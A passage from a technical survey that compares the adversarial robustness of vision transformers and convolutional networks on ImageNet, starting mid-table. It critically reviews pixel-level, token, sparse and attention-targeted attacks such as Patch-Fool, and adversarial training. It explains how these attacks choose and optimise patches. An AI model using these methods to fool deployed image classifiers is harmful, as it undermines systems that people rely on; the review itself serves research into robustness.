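| JFT-300M (300 million) | 5.4 / 8.1 | 9.5 / 13.4 | 19.7 / 19.5 | 17.6 / 17.9 |

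Among models trained on ImageNet alone, the ViT was more robust than the ResNet in all four pairs, although it was the smaller model in three. With the most pretraining data, the two were level in two pairs and the ResNet led by three or four points in the other two. The paper mainly concludes that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets if they have enough pretraining data. That conclusion therefore fits its results on noise, blur and other natural corruptions better than its results on this attack.

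The PGD attack was also fairly weak. Its eight steps, each an eighth of a level, could reach the edge of the budget only if they all went in the same direction, which left little room for later steps to correct earlier ones. Under the one-step attack, the ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M beat the matching ViTs by 6 to 14 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect this is because the ViT's first layer turns a whole image patch into one vector, so that even a single gradient gives a pattern coordinated across the patch. The PGD patterns for ViTs visibly followed the patch grid, while those for ResNets looked less coherent.

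Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) report the strongest results in favour of transformers in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They attacked publicly available models on 1,000 images with 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, and they added it in a later version of the paper. Some of their results follow, in per cent.

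| Model | No attack | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 | 1.2 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| VGG16 (an older CNN) | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 0.5 |

The plain ViTs have a large lead at a budget of 0.001, where Fu and colleagues later found DeiT-S well ahead of ResNet-50. But 0.001 is only a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the image in an ordinary file would round away a change that small. The lead shrinks to a few points at 0.003, and at 0.01, about two and a half levels, AutoAttack reduces every model in the table to zero accuracy.

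The choice of attack also matters. Swin-S appears 14 points more robust than VGG16 under PGD but is 9 points less robust under AutoAttack, because PGD failed to find many of the changes that fool Swin-S. The ranking also depends on which transformer is used to represent the architecture, since Swin-S did worse under AutoAttack than any of the three CNNs in the table.

Shao and colleagues also compared certified robustness. They added random noise to each image, removed it with a trained denoiser, and used the classifier's most frequent answer over many noisy copies. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change to the image below a certain $\ell_2$ length can alter it. At a length of 0.5, they certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Much of this gap existed before any attack, because the denoiser worked less well with the ResNet, whose accuracy on denoised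 images was 47.8%, compared with 64.8% for the ViT.

In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) attacked models on 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly, with budgets of 1, 2 and 4 levels. They state in the abstract that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but their results are mixed. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, ViT-S/16 did best, while the ResNets matched ViT-L/16 and beat ViT-B/16. At 4 levels, the attack fooled every model on at least 98% of the images.

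Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran an attack that changes only the most influential pixels. It fooled every model on all 100 images they tried. It altered less than 1% of the pixels for the plain ViTs, though by large amounts, and more for the CNNs. They count the large changes as a sign that ViTs are robust, but the ViTs were easier to fool if the budget is the number of pixels changed.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, set the loosest limit, 0.062, or about 16 levels. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced all seven of their ImageNet models, three ViTs and four ResNets of different kinds, to 0% accuracy. They conclude that ViTs are just as vulnerable as other models to a white-box attacker. That is true at this limit, but the test cannot show which models are weaker because they all scored 0%.

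In these experiments, many plain ViTs with ordinary training withstood pixel changes of up to about one brightness level better than ResNets did, but the advantage disappeared at 4/255, the perturbation limit RobustBench uses.

### Attacks that do not transfer well

An attacker without access to a model can attack a substitute and hope the altered image also fools the target. Several of the 2021 studies found that this works poorly between ViTs and CNNs. With Bhojanapalli and colleagues' one-level budget, images made to fool ViT-B/16 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-101x1 by 2.5 points, and images made to fool the ResNet lowered the ViT's accuracy by 0.4 points.

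Attacks transferred more often with the larger budget that Mahmood and colleagues used, but still unevenly. The table gives the share of altered images that fooled the second model under the most successful of three attacks.

| Images made to fool | Tested on | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 23.8% |
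| BiT-50x1 (a ResNet pretrained on more data) | ViT-B/16 | 9.8% |

Because attacks transfer poorly between the two architectures, one possible defence is to keep a model of each kind and choose between them at random for each input. Mahmood and colleagues paired a ViT-L/16 with a large pretrained ResNet. An attack on the ViT alone fooled it every time and the ResNet 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed against the pair on about 63% of inputs. They then built a white-box attack that weights the ViT's gradient by its attention map and adds the ResNet's gradient. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. The pair did much better against a black-box attacker who could send 10,000 queries per image, with robust accuracy 32 points higher than a single model's.

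Some of the poor transfer was due to the attacks themselves. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights and optimises a random subset of image patches at each step. Both changes made the altered images more likely to fool other models, and the combined attack also transferred better from ViTs to CNNs. A defender therefore can't assume that the low transfer rates of standard attacks are the most an attacker can achieve.

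### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues proposed that ViTs are more robust because they rely less on high-frequency detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. In their explanation, CNNs learn fine patterns that happen to correlate with the training labels, and a small change to many pixels can easily disturb these patterns.

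To test this, they computed a PGD perturbation for each model and added only its low-frequency or only its high-frequency part to the image. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, when the original attack had a budget of 0.01.

| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

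The high-frequency part alone made the ResNet misclassify almost every image, but the ViT still classified a third of them correctly. Putting convolutional layers in front of the ViT removed most of that resistance.

Shao and colleagues filtered the attack after PGD had finished, so the results show only which frequencies PGD happened to use against each model. An attacker who optimised a high-frequency change from the start might do far better against the ViT. The filters were also unequal, since the low-pass filter kept about 2% of the frequency components and the high-pass filter kept about 73%. It is therefore reasonable to compare two models in the same column, but not the two columns for one model.

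Tests with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also support this. Aldahdooh and colleagues compressed images that PGD had altered by up to 4 levels. ResNet-50's error rate fell from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's fell only from 99.5% to 90.2%. The attack on the ResNet evidently depended on detail that compression removes. When they adapted the attack to account for such processing, the ResNet's error rate after compression rose to 85.4%. They interpreted the attacks differently, however, judging from frequency maps of example images that changes aimed at ResNets were concentrated in low frequencies, while those aimed at ViTs were spread across the whole range.

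Later work agrees with Shao and colleagues about transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered attacks on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, using small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and found that the attacks worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. This describes how the trained models differ but does not show whether attention or training caused the difference.

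### Unequal training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that the early comparisons had set small CNNs against much larger transformers and trained the two differently. They instead compared DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, which has 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the models had almost the same accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

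Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Shao and colleagues had found a 17-point gap between DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 variant, so most of the transformer's advantage disappeared when the models were more closely matched. The remaining gap of about four points is not due to chance, since the test used 50,000 images. With a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

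They therefore turned to *adversarial training*, in which the model learns from attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the result. Bai and colleagues used a single PGD step for the attack and set $\epsilon$ to 4/255. At first DeiT-S learned almost nothing, because the attack and the model's usual heavy distortion of training images together made the images too hard to learn from. Introducing the distortion gradually over the first ten passes through the training data fixed this.

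| Model after adversarial training | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which a network applies to the numbers inside each layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its graph has a sharp corner, while GELU is a smooth curve, which gives adversarial training more useful gradients. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's robust accuracy by nine points and closed the gap with the transformer.

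Bai and colleagues' description of this as giving CNNs the transformers' training recipe is too broad. The ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with the transformer's image distortions. The improvement came from the activation function, which is part of the network, not the training recipe. Each model also kept the optimiser that suited it, so the two never shared a complete recipe. The experiment still shows that a CNN without self-attention can match a transformer of the same size at this budget.

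In the later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues replied that a common training recipe may favour one architecture, and that they preferred to test each model as its designers had tuned it. That approach suits someone choosing among finished models, but it cannot show that attention causes the difference, and their own results suggest that training can matter a lot. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, with a method that keeps the loss low when the parameters change slightly, reached 59.8% under AutoAttack at 0.001. The ordinary ViT-B/16, pretrained on ten times as many images, reached 39.8%. This 20-point difference between two versions of one transformer is larger than the 17 points between DeiT-S and the ResNet.

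### Adversarially trained models since 2021

The two architectures were also similarly robust in other experiments with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Shao and colleagues' ViT reached 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a large CNN, WideResNet-34-10, reached 49.3%. The ViT was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.0% against 81.6%.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used an improved training method to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 4/255. ViT-B rose from 28.81% to 34.62%, and Swin-B from 37.91% to 38.61%, a record at the time. Swin models had been among the weakest in Shao and colleagues' tests of ordinarily trained models, so a model's robustness before adversarial training is evidently a poor guide to its robustness afterwards.

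By February 2025, both convolutional networks and transformers ranked near the top of RobustBench, which ranks models by AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger adaptive attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the large and base versions of both ConvNeXt and Swin among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models at 4/255 on that date. Three more of the 24 were built on the large version of ConvNeXt or Swin. Models of either architecture can therefore be highly robust to pixel-level attacks.

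It is less clear why adversarial training brings the two architectures so close. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the earlier comparisons mostly measured performance and did not analyse what attention does during adversarial training.

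## The first token attack on image transformers

The pixel-level comparisons did not show what happens when an attacker may change only a small part of an image, but may change it freely. Joshi and colleagues tested this in October 2021 by letting the attacker change at most $K$ blocks of pixels that match a transformer's tokens. They report in their abstract that ResNets beat transformers by up to about 30 percentage points in robust accuracy when the attacker changes a single token, but that figure depends on one ResNet. Their other results are less striking, but some are better evidence that transformers are weak against attacks limited in this way.

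### How the attack works

The attack first decides which blocks to change. It divides the image $x$ into blocks $x_1, \dots, x_B$, computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to every pixel value, and gives each block a score equal to the length of its part of the gradient:

$$S(x_b) = \sqrt{\sum_{x_i \in x_b} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|^2}$$

It keeps the $K$ blocks with the highest scores. It then repeatedly moves the values in those blocks along the gradient, with step size $\eta$, and leaves the rest of the image alone:

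$$x_b \leftarrow x_b + \eta \, \nabla_{x_b} L$$

The attack stops when the model gives a wrong answer, or after 100 steps. In the mixed-norm variant, it clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original at the end of every step, as PGD does.

The following table applies the score to three blocks of only four values each, with invented gradients.

| Block | Gradients | Largest gradient | Score | Sum of gradients |
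|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.45, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Block A's score is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16} = 0.5$. With $K = 1$, the attack chooses A, although the most influential value is in B. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises A's values by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. If the mixed-norm limit were 1/255, or about 0.004, clipping would cut all four increases to 0.004.

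The score suits an attacker who can change one block by a small, fixed Euclidean length $r$, because the loss can then rise by about $r$ times the score. When the limit applies to each value separately, the loss can rise by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, and C would be the best choice. The mixed-norm variant keeps the original score, so it may pick a block slightly worse than the best one.

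The attack also chooses its blocks only once, from the unaltered image, and scores each block on its own. There are about 2.3 billion ways to choose five blocks out of 196, so no attacker can try them all. But an attacker limited to one block could try all 196, and might well find a better one than the attack picks. Fu and colleagues later chose the block by the attention it receives instead of by its gradient.

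Another weakness is that the attack's steps are proportional to the gradient, whereas PGD uses only the gradient's sign. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. So, all else being equal, the first step is 40 times smaller for a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 than for one that gives it 0.60. A confident model might survive 100 steps only because the attack moves slowly. Joshi and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They used a step size of 0.2 for ResNet-101 and 0.1 for all the others. By comparison, Gu and colleagues ran their patch attack for 10,000 steps.

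### Earlier attacks on a few pixels

Each part of the method had a precedent in work on older networks. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of using derivatives to choose which pixels to change. Its attack calculates how every output of a network responds to every input value, then uses the result to find the pixels most useful for reaching a chosen wrong class. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average. Joshi and colleagues simplified this calculation to the size of the loss gradient and changed blocks of pixels instead of single pixels.

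Attacking images in blocks was not new either. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) divided ImageNet pictures into regions of 13 by 13 pixels two years before the vision transformer existed. The attack penalised the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the changes in each region, which favours leaving most regions untouched, but it set no fixed limit on how many regions could change. When it made the classifier label an ostrich as a unicycle, the altered regions followed the shape of a unicycle's frame.

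For the mixed-norm variant, Joshi and colleagues cite *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), where the attack changed few pixels and limited the change to each so that people would hardly notice. Joshi and colleagues' own contribution was to match the blocks to a transformer's tokens and run the same attack on several architectures.

### The models and images

Joshi and colleagues ran white-box attacks on eight pretrained models from PyTorch Image Models, a public library. They used a fixed set of about 300 random ImageNet images. Their percentages fit a total of 301, so each image accounts for about a third of a percentage point.

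Four of the models are transformers: two versions of ViT, with 224-pixel and 384-pixel inputs, DeiT, and a distilled DeiT, which also learned from the outputs of another network. Three are convolutional: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Wide ResNet, which has more filters per layer. The eighth, MLP-Mixer, takes image patches as input, as a transformer does, but combines them using learned weights that are the same for every image instead of attention.

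Joshi and colleagues let the attacker alter three patches on ViT-384 but only one on the other models, because ViT-384's input has almost three times as many pixels. The altered share of the image was therefore the same, about 0.5%, and ViT-384's results can be compared with the others' by area. A comparison by number of tokens exaggerates ViT-384's weakness, because the attacker controlled three of its tokens.

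The models' training also differed, as it had in the early pixel-level comparisons. Joshi and colleagues considered the comparison fair because they trained each model with the best settings known for it. Gu and colleagues objected to such comparisons a month later. Among the published models they reviewed, ViT was pretrained on extra data, DeiT was trained on heavily distorted images, and the original ResNet used neither method.

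### One token, without a limit on the change

The next table shows robust accuracy in per cent when the attacker could change the chosen tokens by any amount. The budgets for ViT-384 were three times as large.

| Model | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-384 | 90.03 | 1.33 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-224 | 88.70 | 13.62 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| DeiT | 85.71 | 17.27 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
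| DeiT, distilled | 87.70 | 17.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38 | 19.90 | 4.65 | 0.33 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.04 | 26.57 | 9.96 | 0.66 |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.72 | 26.91 | 5.31 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.71 | 49.50 | 32.22 | 8.64 |

All three ResNets did better than all four transformers at every budget in the table, but the gap of about 30 points is between ResNet-101 and the two DeiTs. ResNet-50 is only 2 points above the distilled DeiT, a difference of six images, and 6 points above ViT-224. The standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the sample is too small to distinguish ResNet-50 from either DeiT and barely large enough to distinguish it from ViT-224.

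The results for two tokens, which make up about 1% of the image, are more consistent. No transformer kept more than three images, while ResNet-50 kept 14, Wide ResNet 30 and ResNet-101 97. Except for ResNet-101, these differences are small as percentages, but every convolutional network kept more images than any transformer.

The set-up for ResNet-101 is also the least clear. Joshi and colleagues call the model "Resnet-101d" in one table, which is the name of a later revision of the original design. A results table in Hugging Face's *Model card for seresnextaa101d_32x8d.ah_in1k* lists that version with an input of 320 by 320 pixels. At that size, a square of 16 by 16 pixels covers 0.25% of the image instead of 0.5%. Joshi and colleagues scaled budgets up for larger inputs, but they do not give the input size or the scaled budget for this model. In *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision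 Transformers*, Joshi, Akula and colleagues repeated the one-token attack on 10,000 images, and ViT-224 scored higher than ResNet-101, at 59.46% against 54.53%.

Joshi and colleagues also conclude that distillation improves robustness to one-token attacks, because the distilled DeiT did better than the ViTs. But the DeiT without distillation was only 0.67 points behind the distilled one, a difference of two images, so most of the DeiTs' advantage over the ViTs came from something else.

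MLP-Mixer also takes image patches as input, but it scored 9 points above the distilled DeiT. This suggests that cutting an image into patches does not by itself explain the transformers' low scores. MLP-Mixer's advantage mostly disappears when the attack changes two tokens. For five tokens, Joshi and colleagues report its score as 0.0% in one table and 5.31% in another. The 5.31% may be a copying error, since it is also the model's score for two tokens.

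Although the attacker could change the chosen tokens by any amount, the changes were often faint. In examples with 20 altered patches, Joshi and colleagues had to brighten the changes tenfold to make them visible. Their published algorithm has no step to keep pixel values within the range of a real image, though an attacker who wants to save the altered picture would need one.

### A limit on each pixel

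Under the mixed-norm attack, robust accuracy was as follows, in per cent.

| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-384 (three times the tokens) | 53.48 | 28.57 | 4.98 |
| ViT-224 | 68.77 | 50.83 | 15.28 |
| DeiT | 72.42 | 46.84 | 6.31 |
| DeiT, distilled | 68.77 | 54.15 | 16.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.44 | 55.81 | 31.22 |
| Wide ResNet | 54.81 | 32.89 | 11.62 |
| MLP-Mixer | 63.78 | 37.87 | 5.98 |
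| ResNet-101 | 69.10 | 55.14 | 32.89 |

When the attack changes one token, ViT-224 and ResNet-101 differ by one correctly classified image, and the plain DeiT has the highest accuracy. With five tokens, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 keep about twice the accuracy of the best transformer, which is the clearest advantage for ordinary ResNets in the paper. The gap is more than 14 points, over four times its standard error, and it remains if ResNet-101 is excluded.

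Wide ResNet does not have that advantage. With five tokens attacked, it classified 11 fewer images correctly than ViT-224. It also scored almost 20 points lower than ResNet-50 here, although it had scored nearly 7 points higher in the one-token attack without a pixel limit. Two convolutional networks can therefore differ as much as a convolutional network and a transformer, and which convolutional network is more robust can depend on the attack budget.

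The size of the pixel limit is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues give it as eight grey levels when describing the models, but as one level, or 1/255, with the results and in the appendix. One level is likelier, because they describe the limit in the appendix as similar to that of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who used one level. The attack would then be surprisingly effective. Changing five tokens, only 2.6% of the image, cut ViT-224's accuracy to 15.28%, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues changed every pixel by up to one level and left their ViT-B/16 models with 5% to 14%. Their PGD attack was fairly weak, which may partly explain the small difference. The uncertainty does not affect the ranking as long as every model had the same limit, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those of other studies.

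Joshi and colleagues' mixed-norm results are compatible with those of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who found ViTs more robust in several comparisons, because the attackers had different perturbation budgets. Joshi and colleagues, however, say that the results contradict each other.

### Scattered pixels

The sparse variant shrinks each block to a single pixel. On a 224 by 224 image, the attacker may change the 256 pixels with the largest gradients, wherever they are, instead of the 256 pixels of one patch. The comparison therefore keeps the number of pixels fixed and varies only their arrangement.

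| Model | 256 scattered pixels | One patch |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-384 | 3.32% | 1.33% |
| ViT-224 | 5.98% | 13.62% |
| DeiT | 4.65% | 17.27% |
| DeiT, distilled | 14.95% | 17.94% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.95% | 19.90% |
| Wide ResNet | 1.33% | 26.57% |
| MLP-Mixer | 5.98% | 26.91% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.59% | 49.50% |

The sparse attack, which changes scattered pixels, did more damage than the patch attack to every model except ViT-384. This is expected because a sparse attack can choose the pixels of any single patch, as well as many other arrangements. With equal pixel budgets, a perfect sparse attack could therefore never do worse than a perfect patch attack. The exception for ViT-384 amounts to six images and could come from the imperfect search or from a difference in how the budgets were scaled.

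Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers are also less robust than ResNets to scattered pixel changes, but their figures only partly support this. ResNet-101 is again the most robust model, but Wide ResNet is the weakest of all eight, and the distilled DeiT classifies three more images correctly than ResNet-50. Scattering the changed pixels instead of confining them to one token makes the attack much stronger against Wide ResNet but only slightly stronger against the distilled DeiT. That would be odd if transformers were vulnerable because the change was concentrated in one token. Joshi and colleagues consider the sparse attack less practical than the token attack because the altered pixels can be anywhere in the image.

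### Squares smaller than a token

In their last experiment, Joshi and colleagues fixed the number of altered squares at five, or 15 for ViT-384, and varied their size. A 16-by-16-pixel square covers one token, and an 8-by-8 square covers a quarter of one. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 16 by 16 | 8 by 8 | 4 by 4 | 1 by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pixels changed at 224 by 224* | *1,280* | *320* | *80* | *5* |
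| ViT-384 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 31.89 | 68.77 |
| ViT-224 | 0.0 | 9.30 | 55.15 | 71.09 |
| DeiT | 0.0 | 8.31 | 68.77 | 78.40 |
| DeiT, distilled | 0.0 | 12.29 | 68.10 | 83.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 11.96 | 40.53 | 62.12 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.66 | 9.63 | 28.24 | 44.85 |
| MLP-Mixer | 5.31 | 17.61 | 54.49 | 76.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.64 | 38.87 | 64.78 | 75.08 |

The 0.06 for ViT-384 must be a misprint, because it is less than one image.

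When the attack changed single pixels or 4 by 4 squares, ViT-224 and both DeiTs were more robust than ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet, often by a wide margin. The DeiTs were also more robust than ResNet-101. When it changed 8 by 8 squares, the three transformers were about as robust as ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet but at least 26 points behind ResNet-101. Joshi and colleagues infer that transformers can compensate for changes within a token, but become less robust than ResNets as the altered square approaches the size of a token.

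The experiment does not isolate the role of the token, because smaller squares also alter fewer pixels. DeiT's accuracy fell from 68.77% to 8.31% as the squares grew from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 pixels, when each was still much smaller than a token. The one-token attack allows a rough comparison, since it changed 256 pixels and the five 8 by 8 squares together contain 320. ViT-224's accuracy was 13.62% with one whole token changed and 9.30% with the five squares, while DeiT's was 17.27% and 8.31%. If transformers could compensate for changes to part of a token, the squares should have hurt them less than the whole token did. The ResNets were also less accurate with the squares. However, the squares altered 25% more pixels, and the attack could place them in five locations instead of one. Four 8 by 8 squares would have been a fairer test, because they contain exactly as many pixels as one token.

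## Attacks aimed at the attention weights

Joshi and colleagues used the same attack on every architecture, and it was not tailored to the inner workings of transformers. In 2022, two groups published attacks designed for transformers, meant to make the other tokens attend to the altered patch. Fu and colleagues introduced Patch-Fool, and Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues introduced Attention-Fool in *Give Me Your Attention*.

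### How one token can capture attention

If one of a ViT's 197 tokens has a score of $s$ and the other 196 all have a score of 0, its attention weight is

$$A = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 196}$$

| Score $s$ | Attention weight | Slope, $A(1-A)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.035 |
| 4 | 21.8% | 0.170 |
| 6 | 67.3% | 0.220 |
| 8 | 93.8% | 0.058 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.009 |

The slope is the rate at which the weight grows as the score rises. It is tiny when the score is low, so a small increase in an ordinary token's score barely changes its weight.

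These weights are for a single query. An altered patch has only one key in each head, so it can score highly with many queries only if those queries point in similar directions. In ViT-B, queries and keys have 64 dimensions per head, and the model divides their dot product by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Suppose that along some direction, every query has a component of 8 and every key has a component of zero. If the attacker raises the component of the patch's key to 8, its dot product with every query rises by 64 and its score by 8. If all scores were equal before the attack, the patch would then receive about 94% of every token's attention in this head.

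### How Patch-Fool works

Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in the chosen image patch by any amount. To choose the patch, the attack runs the model on the unaltered image and adds up the attention that each patch $j$ receives in the fifth layer, over all heads $h$ and all tokens $i$:

$$s_j = \sum_{h,i} A^{(5,h)}_{ij}$$

It picks the patch with the highest total. Fu and colleagues use an early layer because tokens in later layers have already absorbed information from one another, so attention there is a poorer guide to the original image patches. The exact layer matters little. On DeiT-B, the larger version of DeiT, robust accuracy stayed between 21% and 24% whichever of the first six layers they used.

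The attack then changes the patch $p$ to raise both the cross-entropy loss and the attention that the patch receives in every layer $l$:

$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \sum_{h,i} A^{(l,h)}_{ip}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002$$

The two goals can conflict, because a change that attracts attention may also make the correct class more likely. Patch-Fool handles this with a method from multi-task training called PCGrad. Let $g$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and $g_l$ the gradient of the attention term for layer $l$. If their dot product is negative, the attack removes the part of $g_l$ that works against $g$:

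$$g_l' = g_l - \frac{g_l \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

For example, let $g = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (-3, 4)$, and ignore the factor $\alpha$. Their sum is $(-2, 4)$, which would lower the cross-entropy loss. The correction changes $g_l$ to $(0, 4)$, so the sum becomes $(1, 4)$ and the patch can attract attention without lowering the loss. Patch-Fool takes 250 such steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value.

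The correction proved essential. The next table shows DeiT-B's robust accuracy, in per cent, with three versions of the objective.

| Objective | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| Plain sum with the attention term | 63.46 | 16.11 | 1.96 |
| Sum with the correction | 18.95 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Adding the attention term without the correction made the attack far weaker than omitting the term entirely. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor convergence. The size of the attention term may be part of the reason. DeiT-B has 12 layers of 12 heads, each head has 197 queries, and each query's weights sum to 1, so the total attention is 28,368. The term is multiplied by 0.002, so a patch that captured all the attention would add about 57 to the objective. A cross-entropy loss of 7 already means that the correct class has a probability below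 0.1%. The attack could therefore increase its objective much more by attracting attention than by changing the prediction.

With the correction, the attention term lowered robust accuracy by only 3.17 points. Most of Patch-Fool's damage to DeiT-B came from the ordinary loss and the ability to change every pixel in a patch.

### Patch-Fool against matched pairs

Fu and colleagues compared DeiT models with ResNets of similar complexity on 2,500 ImageNet images. ResNets have no attention weights, so the attack on them used only the cross-entropy loss and chose the patch with the largest average gradient. Each cell gives the transformer's accuracy, then the ResNet's, in per cent. Only the last row includes the attention term.

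| Pair | No attack | 1 patch | 2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 | 72.02 / 71.78 | 4.01 / 12.66 | 0.12 / 2.60 |
| DeiT-S, ResNet-50 | 79.53 / 76.15 | 6.25 / 24.00 | 0.20 / 6.65 |
| DeiT-B, ResNet-152 | 81.90 / 78.31 | 22.12 / 22.64 | 1.32 / 7.41 |
| DeiT-B with attention term, ResNet-152 | 81.90 / 78.31 | 18.95 / 22.64 | 1.00 / 7.41 |

DeiT-S is clearly weaker than ResNet-50, by 17.75 points in these figures and 16.31 in the paper's text. The largest models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, are much closer. When both attacks used the same loss and changed one patch, the two models differed by about 13 images, which could easily be chance. DeiT-B falls clearly behind only when the attacker adds the attention term, which has no counterpart for the ResNet, or changes a second patch. With two patches and the same loss, DeiT-B still classified about 33 images correctly, and ResNet-152 about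 185. Joshi and colleagues also found a more consistent difference between the architectures with two tokens than with one.

The method of choosing the patch affected the two architectures differently. These are the results for one patch and the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Random patch | Largest gradient | Most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
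| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | n/a |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | n/a |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | n/a |

Choosing the patch by attention improved the attack by less than three points over a random choice, while choosing it by gradient lowered the ResNets' accuracy by eight to nine points. On the two smaller transformers, choosing by gradient worked less well than choosing at random. Joshi and colleagues had chosen their blocks by gradient, so their attack may have been better suited to ResNets than to transformers. DeiT-S kept only 7.41% accuracy even when the attack used a random patch and the ordinary loss, neither of which is specific to transformers, so its weakness does not depend on an attack that targets attention.

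In an appendix, Fu and colleagues attacked models that had been adversarially trained with pixel changes of up to 4/255. This training raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy under a one-patch attack from 4.01% to 22.48%, and ResNet-18's from 12.66% to 23.48%, so the transformer almost caught up. With two patches it remained behind, at 6.25% against 11.58%. Training against faint changes to the whole image therefore gave some protection against attacks that completely rewrite a small part of it.

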